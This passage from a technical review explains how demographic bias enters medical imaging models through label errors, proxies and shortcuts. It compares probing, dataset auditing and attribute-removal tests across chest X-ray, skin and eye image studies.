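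Jones and colleagues tested random errors of this kind. For 11 combinations of dataset and attribute, they relabeled 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy, trained disease models on the altered labels and tested them on the original ones. They also trained separate networks to predict the group, with AUROCs ranging from 0.64, for sex in eye photographs, to 0.99, for sex in chest X-rays. When this AUROC was below 0.9, the errors didn't significantly reduce the disease models' accuracy for either group. As it rose above 0.9, the models lost more accuracy for the mislabeled group, while their accuracy for the other group was mostly unaffected.

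But all the combinations above 0.9 were chest X-rays, and all those below were skin or eye images, so the experiment can't separate the effect of recognizing the group from other differences between these datasets.

A model can also pick up a biased pattern from its prompt, without any training. *BiasICL* (2025) tested models that process both images and text by including a few labeled examples in the prompt. When one demographic group had more positive labels in these examples, the models picked up the difference in most combinations of model and dataset.

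### Missing people, wrong labels and proxies

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of these problems on seven datasets, two of them medical, in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*. They either removed people in the disadvantaged group from the training data or changed some of that group's positive labels to negative. They left the test data unaltered. The table shows the gap in true-positive rates between the groups, in percentage points, for four of their comparisons.

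| Dataset and attribute | AUROC for predicting the attribute | Original data | Whole group removed | 20% of positives mislabeled | All positives mislabeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.998 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Skin images, skin type | 0.89 | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |
| Census income, sex | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Census employment, race | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

For the chest X-rays, mislabeling a fifth of the women who had a disease widened the gap more than leaving all women out of the training data. The researchers conclude that people overemphasize underrepresentation in training data, though they warn against using this as an excuse to neglect inclusion. The result depends on the disease looking similar in men and women. If it looked different in women, a model trained only on men would presumably do much worse.

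Label errors widened the gap most where other features predicted the demographic attribute well. When the researchers removed the features most correlated with sex from the census income data, one at a time, the errors had less effect on the gap. This is better evidence that proxies matter than a comparison between different kinds of images. Errors can do harm even when the gap is small. In the employment data, where race was hard to predict, the true-positive rate fell for both groups.

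In six of eight comparisons with a fifth of the labels wrong, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training gave a smaller gap than including it. In five of those six, though, the difference was smaller than the variation between training runs.

A group's small share of the data may not explain a model's poor results for that group. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.853 for men and 0.798 for women in the Stanford archive, and links the difference to men's 65.6% share of the data. Yet Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant sex difference in AUROC in the same archive for any of their 117 models.

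### Looking for biased labels without correct ones

Ceccon and colleagues also propose a test for label bias that doesn't require correct labels. It compares how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, both within each group and between groups. The test detected most of the errors they had introduced. But in the example of the mild cases, the model that copies the doctors' errors ranks cases perfectly by their recorded labels in both groups, so the test would not detect the bias.

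In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) look for labels that contradict a model's most confident predictions. This method has a similar weakness, because if a model has fully learned the labeling errors, its confident predictions will match them. To reduce the bias, developers also have to correctly identify which group has the cleaner labels.

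AEquity, the method introduced in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, helps developers decide whether to collect more data or change the label. It uses learning curves, which show how a network's error falls as the amount of training data grows:

1. Take a small sample with equal numbers from each group, such as 1,024 patients.
2. For each group and label, train a network to compress the patients' data and rebuild it, using more and more patients.
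3. From the shape of the curve, estimate how many patients the network needs. The base-2 logarithm of this number is the group's AEq value.
4. If the values for the same label differ greatly between groups, the label may mean different things in each, so look for one with a smaller difference.
5. Calculate the value for the groups combined. If it isn't higher than the separate values, collect more data from both groups equally. If it is higher, give priority to the disadvantaged group.

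The researchers tried this on the care-management data. Among patients with high predicted total costs, the AEq values for Black and White patients differed by 0.47, meaning one group needed about 1.4 times as many patients as the other. When they used chronic conditions instead, the difference was not significant. The AEquity result therefore matched Obermeyer and colleagues' finding that chronic conditions were the less biased label.

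The researchers used AEquity to decide which patients to add to the chest X-ray training data. The gap in AUROC between Black and White patients narrowed by between 29% and 96.5%, depending on the finding. For consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), the gap narrowed, but AUROC fell by 0.04 in both groups. The gains were smaller with a more accurate type of network, where the gap for collapsed lung, for example, narrowed only from 0.074 to 0.070.

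A difference in AEq values doesn't prove that a label is wrong, because one group's illnesses may really be more varied. If the label is wrong, someone still has to find a better one. Obermeyer and colleagues found one because their hospital also had diagnoses and laboratory results. The AEquity paper didn't test the chest X-ray labels for bias because it lacked more reliable labels to compare them with.

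## How can hidden demographic information in a model or dataset be detected?

Researchers can look for hidden demographic information by testing whether a model's embedding, or the raw data, predicts patients' sex, age and race, which many hospitals record. This is easier than looking for wrong labels, which are hard to find without correct ones to compare them with.

### How to run a probe

A probe tests an embedding for one attribute at a time, such as sex:

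1. Freeze the trained model's weights and remove its last layer.
2. Run each image through the model and save the embedding along with the patient's recorded sex.
3. Divide the patients, not the images, into training, validation and test groups.
4. Train a small classifier to predict sex from the training embeddings, using the validation group to choose its settings.
5. Calculate its AUROC on the test group.
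6. Repeat the last two steps with control labels, which contain no information about sex, and with comparison networks that never learned to detect disease.

The third step matters because archives often hold several images of the same person. The two chest X-ray archives that Glocker and colleagues used average 3.0 images per patient at Stanford and 4.2 in Boston. Suppose a random 60% of the images go into the training data. If a patient has three X-rays and one is in the test data, there is an 84% chance that at least one of the others is in the training data. The probe could then succeed by recognizing the patient.

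The simplest control is to train the probe on shuffled labels and test it on new patients. The AUROC should be about 0.5, and repeating the shuffle many times shows how much the score varies by chance. The score on the training data is not informative, because a linear probe on an embedding with 1,024 entries can almost always separate 1,025 images perfectly, even with random labels. Another control assigns one random label to all of a patient's images. If the probe consistently predicts these labels better than chance on the test data, some patients are probably in both the training and test data.

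Chance variation in a probe's AUROC depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. If the embedding contains no information about the attribute, the standard deviation of the AUROC is √((m + n + 1)/(12mn)), where m and n are the numbers of test patients in the two groups. With 1,000 patients in each, 95% of scores fall between about 0.47 and 0.53. With 1,000 in one group and 20 in the other, the range is 0.37 to 0.63. Unequal groups also make accuracy misleading. White patients account for 78% of the Stanford images in the study by Glocker and colleagues, so a probe that always predicts "White" is right 78% of the time, but its AUROC is only 0.5.

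A linear probe adds up weighted entries, as the model's own last layer does, so it measures what that layer could use. A non-linear probe, such as a small neural network, can also use combinations of entries. Suppose two entries always have the same sign in women and opposite signs in men, and each is positive half the time in both sexes. No weighted sum can tell the sexes apart, so a linear probe scores 0.5, but a probe that multiplies the entries scores 1.0. Anyone who plans to reuse a foundation model should run both kinds, since developers may add a non-linear classifier to it. But non-linear probes need more data and overfit more easily.

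Even a well-run probe describes only one set of patients. Parikh and colleagues showed that an entry that describes only a disease can reveal a person's group if the disease is more common in that group. To rule this out, researchers can run the probe separately on patients with and without the disease. If it still predicts group better than chance, a difference in prevalence can't be the reason, though the groups might differ in how severe the disease is. The same check can find demographic information that remains within diagnosis groups after researchers try to erase it.

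### Comparing the disease model with other networks

Gichoya and colleagues had already probed a disease model for race. Glocker and colleagues ran the same probe on four versions of one network to examine what its results mean. The table shows the AUROC for distinguishing each racial group from the other two in the Stanford archive.

| What the network learned from | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
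| Disease labels, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease labels, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained only on White patients had no racial differences to learn from, and the one trained on photographs had never processed an X-ray. Both scored about the same as the full disease model, so, as with sex, the score isn't evidence that the disease model learned to recognize race.

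An embedding can reveal an attribute that the model's predictions ignore. Suppose one entry of the embedding equals d + s and another equals d − s, where d is the strength of the signs of disease and s is 1 for women and −1 for men. The last layer can add the two entries to get 2d, which doesn't depend on sex. A probe can subtract them to get 2s and predict sex perfectly. Because the last layer and the probe can weight the same entries differently, researchers need to know whether the direction that separates the sick from the healthy also separates demographic groups.

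### Multitask training and the feature space

To test whether sex or race helped to detect disease, Glocker and colleagues trained another network to predict all three together, with a separate last layer for each. If either helped, the disease predictions might have improved, but they didn't. In the Stanford archive, the AUROC for "no finding" was 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the network trained only on disease.

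The researchers point out that this could mean either that sex and race do not help or that the original disease network was already using them. But probes on the original network scored lower than the multitask network, by an average of about 0.17 for race and 0.07 for sex. The disease network therefore separated the groups much less clearly than a network of the same design could. This makes it less likely that it was already using sex and race, though even a weak signal can affect predictions.

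They then applied principal component analysis to the embeddings and plotted the first four components for 1,000 patients from each racial group. In the disease network, the first component separated patients with fluid around the lungs from those with no finding. Younger patients clustered near the "no finding" end, but sex and race showed no obvious pattern. Yet a probe could predict sex well from the same embeddings. A plot can easily miss an attribute because four components leave out most of what an embedding's 1,024 entries can hold.

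In the multitask network, sex was clearest in the first component, disease in the second, and race in the third and fourth. This suggests that a network can encode sex and race strongly but largely separately from disease.

The disease network's predictions gave some evidence of a connection. Its scores for fluid around the lungs were distributed differently for Black patients than for White or Asian patients, and both differences were statistically significant.

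### Resampling the test set

Glocker and colleagues drew images from the test set, allowing repeats, to match the racial groups, and used this resampled data for their plots and statistical tests. Resampling nearly closed the gap in wrong "no finding" results in the Boston archive. In the Stanford archive, the rates of these errors were 23% for Black patients and 20% for White patients before resampling, and 20% for both afterward.

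After resampling, the model still detected a smaller share of cases of fluid around the lungs in Black patients than in White patients. At the chosen threshold, it detected 71% of cases in Black patients and 77% in White patients before resampling, and 72% and 78% afterward. In the Boston archive, the rates after resampling were 80% for Black patients and 85% for White patients.

When a gap between groups disappears after resampling, the mix of patients in the test set probably caused it. Results from models trained on one archive and tested on the other support this, because most gaps depended on the test set rather than the training set. When a gap remains, the model might be using race, but the labels might also be wrong more often for one group, which resampling can't correct.

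### Auditing a dataset before training

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) introduced G-AUDIT. Unlike probes, which need a trained model, G-AUDIT checks a dataset before anyone trains a disease model on it. The researchers work at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. According to ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026), the study has since appeared in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*.

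G-AUDIT calculates two scores for each recorded attribute, whether it describes the patient or how someone collected the data. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the label:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label Y, measured in bits, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute A is known. G-AUDIT adjusts the result for chance and rescales it so that 1 means a perfect match.

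ICT&health describes a set of skin images from two clinics, one of which mainly treated people at high risk of skin cancer. If each clinic supplied half of the images, and cancer appeared in 50% of those from the high-risk clinic and 25% of those from the other, knowing the clinic would reduce the uncertainty about the diagnosis from 0.954 to 0.906 bits. This reduction, the clinic's utility, is only about 0.05 bits, yet a model that recognized only the clinic would predict cancer with an AUROC of 0.63.

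Detectability measures how well a network can predict the attribute from the input once the label is accounted for:

1. Divide the dataset into equal parts.
2. Hold out one part, train a network on the others to predict the attribute, and record its predictions for the held-out part. Repeat until every image has a prediction Â.
3. If the disease affects the input, as skin cancer affects a photograph, train separate networks on images with and without the disease. Otherwise, a network could predict the clinic by detecting cancer.
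4. Calculate MI(A; Â), the information the predictions contain about the true attribute.
5. Plot detectability against utility, and ask experts about the attributes that score high on both.

The third step is a mistake if the input influences the label rather than the reverse. Drenkow and colleagues give the example of predicting death. Suppose injuries and disease are unrelated in the whole population. Among patients who died, those without injuries are more likely to have had a disease, so looking only at deaths creates a link between the two.

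### What G-AUDIT found in skin images

The researchers applied G-AUDIT to a public archive of 25,331 skin images with benign or malignant lesions, leaving out any with missing attributes.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
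| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin color | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Year, height and width scored highest on both measures. A photograph's dimensions have no medical meaning, but they can identify the camera or clinic. The researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions before training, so the networks must have inferred the original size from other traces. Skin color was fairly easy to detect, but it revealed almost nothing about whether a lesion was malignant. A model trained on this archive could therefore encode skin color, but using it as a shortcut would do little to improve the model's predictions.

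If half of the patients are women and a network predicts sex correctly about 74% of the time for both women and men, its predictions contain 0.17 bits of information about sex. The detectability score in the table, 0.168, is close to this, so it doesn't mean that sex is well hidden.

An attribute can also have low utility despite a large difference between groups if one of the groups is small. Suppose 40% of images from light-skinned patients and 20% of those from dark-skinned patients show cancer. If the groups are equally large, skin color provides 0.035 bits of information about the diagnosis. If only 5% of patients have dark skin, it provides 0.006 bits. G-AUDIT would rank skin color much lower in the second case, even though the difference in prevalence is the same.

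To estimate how much damage a shortcut could do, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial, easily visible mark to the images. In the training data, the mark partly matched the diagnosis, and they could adjust its utility. In the test data, they reversed the match so that the mark always indicated the wrong diagnosis. When the mark's utility equaled that of the riskiest real attributes, the AUROC for malignancy fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because the link between a real clinic and cancer is unlikely to reverse completely. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a real shortcut of this kind, in which a model associated doctors' markings on the skin with cancer and produced 40% more false positives when they were present.

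G-AUDIT can test only recorded attributes. For example, one of the two clinics often placed rulers next to lesions, but the skin audit had no entry for rulers. The method also scores attributes separately, so it can miss several weak ones that are informative together. A high score on both measures doesn't prove that an attribute is a shortcut, since real signs of disease score high too.

### Clinical specialty as a proxy for sex and race

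Drenkow and colleagues also audited 5,201 passages from medical records at Johns Hopkins, which people had labeled for language that might stigmatize a patient. Each passage contained a word such as "claims", which can express doubt about a patient but is harmless in "insurance claims", with ten words on either side. The audit covered three tasks, on language about patients' credibility, compliance with treatment, and appearance or demeanor.

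For compliance and appearance, clinical specialty had a higher utility than race or sex. Specialty can stand in for both, because all the obstetrics and gynecology patients were women and about 95% of the pediatrics patients were Black. A model that learned how often each specialty uses stigmatizing language could therefore treat groups differently without separately detecting anyone's sex or race. An audit limited to sex and race would have missed the attribute most likely to act as a shortcut.

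An earlier study of the same records probed models trained on these tasks and found that they probably encoded no more about sex and race than the specialty could explain, except for sex in the credibility task. G-AUDIT gave a matching result, with sex in the credibility task the most detectable attribute across all three tasks. But its utility was low, so using it would have helped the model little.

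In a broader comparison using records of 34,386 intensive-care patients, the researchers ranked attributes by how well a classifier could detect them in the data and by how well a probe could predict them from a model trained to predict death. The rank correlation was between 0.75 and 0.92, depending on the type of classifier. Auditing a dataset before training can therefore give a good idea of what a model will encode. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing measurements, such as an unrecorded temperature, which the data marked with a negative number.

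### Running many detectors together

In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) present open-source software that combines more than 20 methods for detecting shortcuts. They tested 13 that need only embeddings, labels and the patients' attributes. These include probes, a method that sorts embeddings into clusters and checks for differences between groups, and several measures of unequal predictions. The software counts how many methods detect a problem.

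The researchers first tried 12 of the detectors on artificial embeddings in which they controlled the difference between two groups. When the difference was 0.2 standard deviations in a few entries, five detectors reported it. At 0.8 and above, eight did. Three detectors reported a problem every time, even when there was no difference. Requiring seven detectors to agree eliminated these false alarms but also missed the difference of 0.2.

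They then tested chest X-ray embeddings from several foundation models. The table shows the results for RAD-DINO, a model designed for X-rays. A fourth detector, which measures how the signal is spread across the embedding, also gave constant false alarms on artificial embeddings with 512 entries. RAD-DINO's embeddings have 768 entries, so the last row excludes that detector too.

| Detectors reporting a problem | Sex, Stanford | Race, Stanford | Sex, Boston | Race, Boston |
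|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Without the three that always report one | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Also without the fourth | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The agreement looks much weaker without the unreliable detectors. For race in the Boston archive, only the clustering method remains. The counts are also of little use for comparing attributes, because age and race trigger exactly the same detectors in every model. Cajas and colleagues attribute this to the yes-or-no thresholds.

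For comparison, the researchers tested a model's embeddings of 10,000 celebrity photographs for links between sex and labels for blond hair, heavy makeup and attractiveness. Ten of the 13 detectors found each link. Three of those ten always report a problem, and without them the count is seven of ten. The detectors' results therefore agree more when a signal is strong and visible, and in such cases a single probe would probably be enough.

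### Positive and negative results

Glocker and colleagues compare a probe to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity but unknown specificity. They argue that a model can't use an attribute its embedding doesn't contain, so a negative result rules out reliance on that attribute, while a positive result is only a reason to test whether the model uses it.

A positive result can also mislead researchers about where the information comes from. Dartmouth Health, a US hospital system, describes research in which models seemed to predict from knee X-rays whether people drank beer. The models often relied on differences in equipment or on markers of which clinic took the X-ray. When the researchers tried to remove such cues, the models used others.

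Negative results are less reliable than the comparison with a perfectly sensitive test suggests. The probes in ShortKit-ML missed race in every chest X-ray model. Cajas and colleagues suggest that these models encode race in a weaker or non-linear form. But their probes may have missed a moderate linear signal, because they used only 2,000 images from the Stanford archive and counted a result as positive only above a threshold. Glocker and colleagues' linear probes had scored about 0.78 for race in the same archive, with a different network and 76,205 training images.

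The results for separate diagnoses also suggest that sample size matters. In the Stanford archive, the probe detected sex in the three diagnosis groups with more than 700 images but missed it in the two with fewer than 300. Size can't be the whole explanation, because in the Boston archive the probe detected sex in a group of only 239 images.

A network can even use an attribute without leaving a trace of it in the embedding. In the earlier example of broken wrists, cracks look fainter in small bones. An early layer could use bone size to correct for this and pass on only the corrected intensity of the crack. A probe on the embedding would then detect nothing about sex, although the network would miss more fractures in women if it couldn't measure bone size.

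## How can one tell whether a model uses the information?

Researchers test whether a model uses information about sex or race by changing or removing that information and checking what happens to the predictions. A probe can't show whether the model uses the information because it leaves the model unchanged. Researchers disagree about what counts as use, which partly explains why their tests can seem to conflict.

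### Proxy use

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) splits a model into an intermediate calculation and everything that follows it. The model uses a proxy for race if the intermediate result is strongly associated with race and also influences the final decision.

The table applies this definition to three rules for offering loans, adapted from their examples. Suppose a city has four ZIP codes with equal populations. All residents of two are White, all residents of the other two are Black, and half the residents of each ZIP code have a strong interest in a loan.

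| The bank offers a loan to | White people offered a loan | Black people offered a loan | Proxy for race? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the White areas | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Everyone in one White area and one Black area | 50% | 50% | No |
| Interested people in the White areas and uninterested people in the Black areas | 50% | 50% | Yes |

The last two rules both satisfy demographic parity. Choosing one White and one Black area doesn't use race, because living in one of those two areas reveals nothing about a person's race. The rule about interest does use it, because the bank must work out whether someone lives in a White area. Among Black people, it then offers loans only to those who are unlikely to accept them. Comparing outcomes by race would not reveal this, so an auditor has to examine how the rule makes its decisions.

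Datta and colleagues measure association as

1 − (H(X | Z) + H(Z | X)) / H(X, Z),

where X is the intermediate result, Z is the protected attribute and H is uncertainty in bits. Living in a White area scores 1. The ZIP code itself scores only 0.5, because it reveals race but race doesn't reveal which of two ZIP codes someone lives in. Without this two-way requirement, almost any detailed feature would count as a proxy.

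Influence is the chance that a decision changes when one person's intermediate result is replaced with that of a randomly chosen person. For the rule about interest, influence is 50%, because half of the replacements use a result from the other kind of area, and each of those reverses the decision.

In one test, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict income from census data without gender. The tree split first on relationship status, whose values included "husband" and "wife". Whether it is acceptable to use a feature associated with gender is a separate judgment that the researchers leave to people. In a Japanese credit dataset, for example, joblessness was associated with gender, but a lender might have a good reason to consider it.

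Their software examines the individual expressions in a model, so it can miss many weak proxies that matter only in combination. It also doesn't work on deep networks, which they expect will require new methods.

### Proxy discrimination

In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Michael Tschantz compares earlier definitions of a proxy. Some authors call any feature that correlates with race a proxy. Others also require that the model use the feature, that its decisions differ by race, or that the feature be useful because it correlates with race.

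He gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle cell allele. The result correlates with race, and a model that predicts sickle cell anemia will use it, so the test meets a definition of proxy discrimination based only on correlation and use. Yet the test is direct evidence of the disease, so the label seems odd. A definition that depends on why the feature is useful avoids this problem. According to Nirek Sharma, the US Federal Reserve has such a definition, under which a proxy predicts the outcome only through its association with the group.

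*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes a check for regressions, which is to add the protected attribute back and see whether the weights of the other features change. In the earlier example of recorded need, the district feature had a weight of −0.4 when the group was left out and zero when it was included, so it was useful only as a proxy. The weight of the sickle cell test should hardly change when race is added. In the paper's interpretation, such a check is compatible with New York's insurance rules, which require insurers to show that the characteristics they use don't serve as unlawful proxies.

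Tschantz concludes that proxy discrimination has no single correct definition and that the term covers several related concerns. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, writes that US law has no clear test for the use of variables that stand in for race.

No single weight in a deep network represents a proxy such as a patient's apparent age, so researchers change what the whole network encodes.

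### Shortcut testing

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, trained many versions of a disease model that encoded age to different degrees, then checked whether the versions that encoded it more strongly were less fair:

1. Add a second output to the network, so that it predicts both the disease and the patient's age.
2. Vary how much the age predictions affect training. A positive setting rewards the network for encoding age, and a negative one penalizes it.
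3. Train five networks at each of 25 settings, for a total of 125.
4. Freeze each network and measure how accurately a probe can predict age from its embedding.
5. Measure how much each network's true-positive and false-positive rates change with age.
6. Calculate the rank correlation between the probe's error and the unfairness. If it is significantly negative, networks that encode age more strongly are less fair, which Brown and colleagues interpret as a shortcut.

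They tested this on X-rays from the US government hospital's archive, with fluid around the lungs as the disease. Patients with fluid were 51.3 years old on average, and those without it were 48.2. To strengthen the link between age and disease, they dropped some older patients without fluid and some younger patients with it. They also made a balanced version in which the ages of the two groups roughly matched.

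| Training data | Correlation between age error and unfairness | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Original (3-year age gap) | −0.224 | Yes |
| Biased (11-year age gap) | −0.668 | Yes |
| Balanced | 0.116 | No |

The experiment also shows that a probe alone can't establish whether a model uses the information. Among networks whose embeddings predicted age to within about nine years, error rates differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age for those trained on balanced data and 47% for those trained on biased data. These percentages are changes in odds, estimated by logistic regression. If a model detects 80% of cases at one age, a 47% increase in the odds of detection raises that to 85%.

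The researchers also tested whether race acted as a shortcut in networks that detect an enlarged heart in the Stanford X-rays. This time they measured encoding by the probe's AUROC, so a positive correlation indicates a shortcut. The correlation was 0.469. Some of the fairer networks were as accurate as the original.

In a set of skin photographs, patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than patients with other conditions. The model encoded age strongly and detected acne much less often in older patients, but the correlation was −0.177 and not significant. Brown and colleagues conclude a shortcut probably isn't the main cause of the unfairness, and suggest acne may look different or be labeled less accurately in older people. But they count a correlation of −0.224 in the original X-rays as evidence of a shortcut, and with at most 125 networks in each experiment, the two values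 are too close to support opposite conclusions. The X-ray evidence is convincing mainly because the correlation grew when the researchers strengthened the bias and disappeared when they removed it.

The test shows whether an attribute drives unfairness but not how large the effect is. It also defines a shortcut by its effect on fairness, so it wouldn't count every use of an attribute as a shortcut. In the earlier example of broken wrists, weakening the information about bone size would make the model less fair, so the correlation would have the opposite sign.

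### Removing one attribute at a time

Another way to test whether a model relies on an attribute is to remove it from the embedding and measure how much accuracy the model loses. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed this approach for language models.

Kim and colleagues applied the idea to chest X-rays from the Boston hospital, using a method called residualization:

1. For each entry of the embedding, use linear regression to estimate how its value changes with the attribute.
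2. Subtract that part. If an entry is 0.3 higher on average in women, for example, subtract about 0.3 from every woman's value.
3. Retrain the last layer to detect a finding, such as fluid around the lungs.
4. Record how much the AUROC falls.

The analysis covered all 1,440 combinations of 24 attributes (age, sex, race, body mass index and 20 diagnoses), 10 findings and 6 foundation models. The table shows averages for five of the attributes. The third column measures how strongly each attribute is associated with the findings, where 0 means no association.

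| Attribute | AUROC of a probe | Association with the findings | AUROC lost after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.383 | 0.018 |
| Atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) | 0.775 | 0.347 | 0.015 |
| Age | – | 0.226 | 0.012 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.830 | 0.237 | 0.0015 |
| Sex | 0.942 | 0.091 | less than 0.001 |

Age has no probe AUROC because it isn't a yes-or-no attribute, but a probe could explain 56% of its variation.

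Kim and colleagues used odds ratios to measure association. Suppose 40% of X-rays from patients with heart failure show fluid around the lungs, compared with 20% of other X-rays. The odds are 40/60 = 0.67 and 20/80 = 0.25, so the odds ratio is 0.67/0.25 = 2.7. They then took the logarithm of the ratio and ignored its sign, so that doubling the odds counts the same as halving them.

This association explained 50.6% of the variation in AUROC loss across the 1,440 combinations. For the yes-or-no attributes, adding how well a probe could predict the attribute explained only 0.6 percentage points more. The choice of foundation model made no detectable difference, though a comparison of six models could miss a small one.

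Odds ratios are a rough guide to which attributes to test first, but they don't predict the loss from removing an attribute well enough to replace the test. Race had a slightly stronger average association with the findings than age did, yet removing age caused eight times the loss. Kim and colleagues explain that race was associated with only a few findings, largely through other illnesses. When they fitted the relationship between odds ratios and losses on nine findings at a time and applied it to the tenth, it predicted the loss better than a simple average for only six of the ten.

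A loss of accuracy also doesn't show that the model is biased. Heart failure can enlarge the heart and cause fluid to collect around the lungs, so removing everything that correlates with heart failure also removes direct evidence of these findings. Removing everything that correlates with age could have the same effect.

### Matching sick and healthy patients

Ritvij Sharma designed a test to separate an age or sex shortcut from an overlap, in which the disease changes the image in some of the same ways as aging. It relies on the fact that a shortcut is useful only if age or sex predicts the diagnosis:

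1. Find the direction in the embedding that separates women from men, and the one that separates patients aged 60 or older from younger ones. Remove both, retrain the disease classifier and record the AUROC lost.
2. Pair each sick patient with a healthy patient of the same sex whose age is within two years.
3. Repeat the removal using only these pairs. If the model was using a shortcut, the loss should disappear, because age and sex no longer predict who is sick. If there is an overlap, some loss should remain.
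4. As a control, reassign the ages and sexes at random, remove the resulting directions and subtract this loss. Removing any two directions can cost some accuracy.
5. Repeat with 20 random sets of pairs, in case one happens to be unusual.

A model may well use age as a shortcut for detecting glaucoma in PAPILA, a set of eye photographs, because the healthy volunteers are younger than the glaucoma patients. The set has 87 eyes with glaucoma and 333 healthy ones. Sharma could match 79 of the eyes with glaucoma to healthy eyes by age, too few to match on sex as well. In the table, a negative loss means accuracy improved.

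| Foundation model | AUROC lost, all eyes | AUROC lost beyond the control, matched eyes | Sets of pairs with a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| RETFound | 0.057 | −0.017 | 1 of 20 |
| DINOv2 | 0.090 | −0.003 | 8 of 20 |
| Dual-IFM | 0.032 | −0.010 | 1 of 20 |

The loss disappeared in all three models. They still detected glaucoma in the matched eyes, with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.80, while predictions from age and sex alone were no better than chance. Sharma concludes that the models had used age as a shortcut in addition to real signs of the disease.

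Sharma ran the same test on a larger set of eye photographs, ODIR-5K, and on the government hospital's chest X-rays. Removing age and sex lowered the AUROC in all 12 combinations of model and disease, by 0.008 to 0.090. Matching on age eliminated the loss for fluid around the lungs, except for less than 0.001 in one model. For an enlarged heart, a loss of 0.002 to 0.008 remained in all three chest X-ray models. Also matching on sex eliminated this loss, so it came from the models using sex as a shortcut, not from an overlap. The same happened with one model's glaucoma predictions in ODIR-5K.

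### Checking the test against known answers

Sharma checked the method by altering data so that he knew the correct answer. In the first check, he kept all the ODIR-5K eyes with glaucoma but chose younger healthy eyes, which widened the average age gap from 5.3 to 9.3 years. This added age bias raised RETFound's loss across all the eyes from 0.030 to 0.058 but barely changed the matched loss, which was 0.006 before and 0.005 after.

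He then created an overlap by shifting the embeddings of sick patients toward greater age. In the chest X-rays, a shift of half a standard deviation produced a matched loss of 0.024, so the test detected the overlap.

Finally, he invented disease labels that depended partly on age, which created a pure age shortcut. The test should have found no overlap. It found none in any trial with RETFound, but wrongly found one in three of six trials with DINOv2, with losses of up to 0.005. Sharma therefore treats 0.005 as the test's resolution and doesn't interpret smaller losses as an overlap.

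The 0.005 figure comes from ODIR-5K, which has 6,713 photographs. PAPILA is much smaller, and its results for individual sets of pairs ranged from a loss of 0.007 to a gain of 0.041. The test could easily miss an overlap larger than 0.005 in PAPILA.

The test can also miss a large overlap. In ODIR-5K, shifting the sick patients' embeddings by half a standard deviation added about 0.10 to the loss across all eyes, but the matched loss was only 0.007. Sharma explains that the classifier rebuilt much of the missing signal from other parts of the embedding. In another version, he based the labels on the age direction, and the test found no overlap. So a loss that nearly disappears after matching doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut.

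For PAPILA, there is some other evidence of a shortcut. If the model uses age only because glaucoma patients are older, removing age should reduce the model's performance mainly when it compares patients from different age groups. Such comparisons accounted for 0.051 of the loss of 0.057 for RETFound, but only 0.056 of 0.090 for DINOv2, where the evidence is therefore weaker. Sharma also compared the ten healthy eyes that RETFound scored highest for glaucoma with the ten it scored lowest. The high-scoring eyes were 15 years older on average, but the size of the hollow in the optic disc, an important sign of glaucoma, was similar in both groups, though twenty eyes are too few to rule out a difference.

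### Do the results conflict?

Kim and colleagues found that chest X-ray models hardly rely on sex or race, while the other two studies found shortcuts involving both. The table compares their chest X-ray results.

| | Brown and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Sharma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | US government, Stanford | Boston | US government |
| Age | Shortcut for fluid around the lungs | AUROC loss of 0.012 | Shortcut for fluid and an enlarged heart |
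| Sex | Not tested | AUROC loss below 0.001 | Shortcut for an enlarged heart |
| Race | Shortcut for an enlarged heart | AUROC loss of 0.0015 | Not tested |

The studies largely agree about age. Brown and colleagues and Sharma used very different methods and found an age shortcut for the same disease in the same archive. Removing age and sex together lowered the scores of Sharma's chest X-ray models by between 0.013 and 0.026. Kim and colleagues measured a similar drop of 0.012 for age alone, but they didn't match patients, so their result could reflect a shortcut, an overlap or both.

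The results for sex are also compatible, because Kim and colleagues averaged over ten findings. If removing sex lowered performance by 0.005 for an enlarged heart and had no effect on the other nine findings, the average drop would be 0.0005. The comparison groups differed too. Sharma compared sick patients with people whose X-rays showed no disease, who were about five years younger. Kim and colleagues used only X-rays whose reports clearly confirmed or ruled out each finding, so many of their negative cases probably had some other illness. A demographic attribute is less useful for prediction if it differs less between the positive and negative cases.

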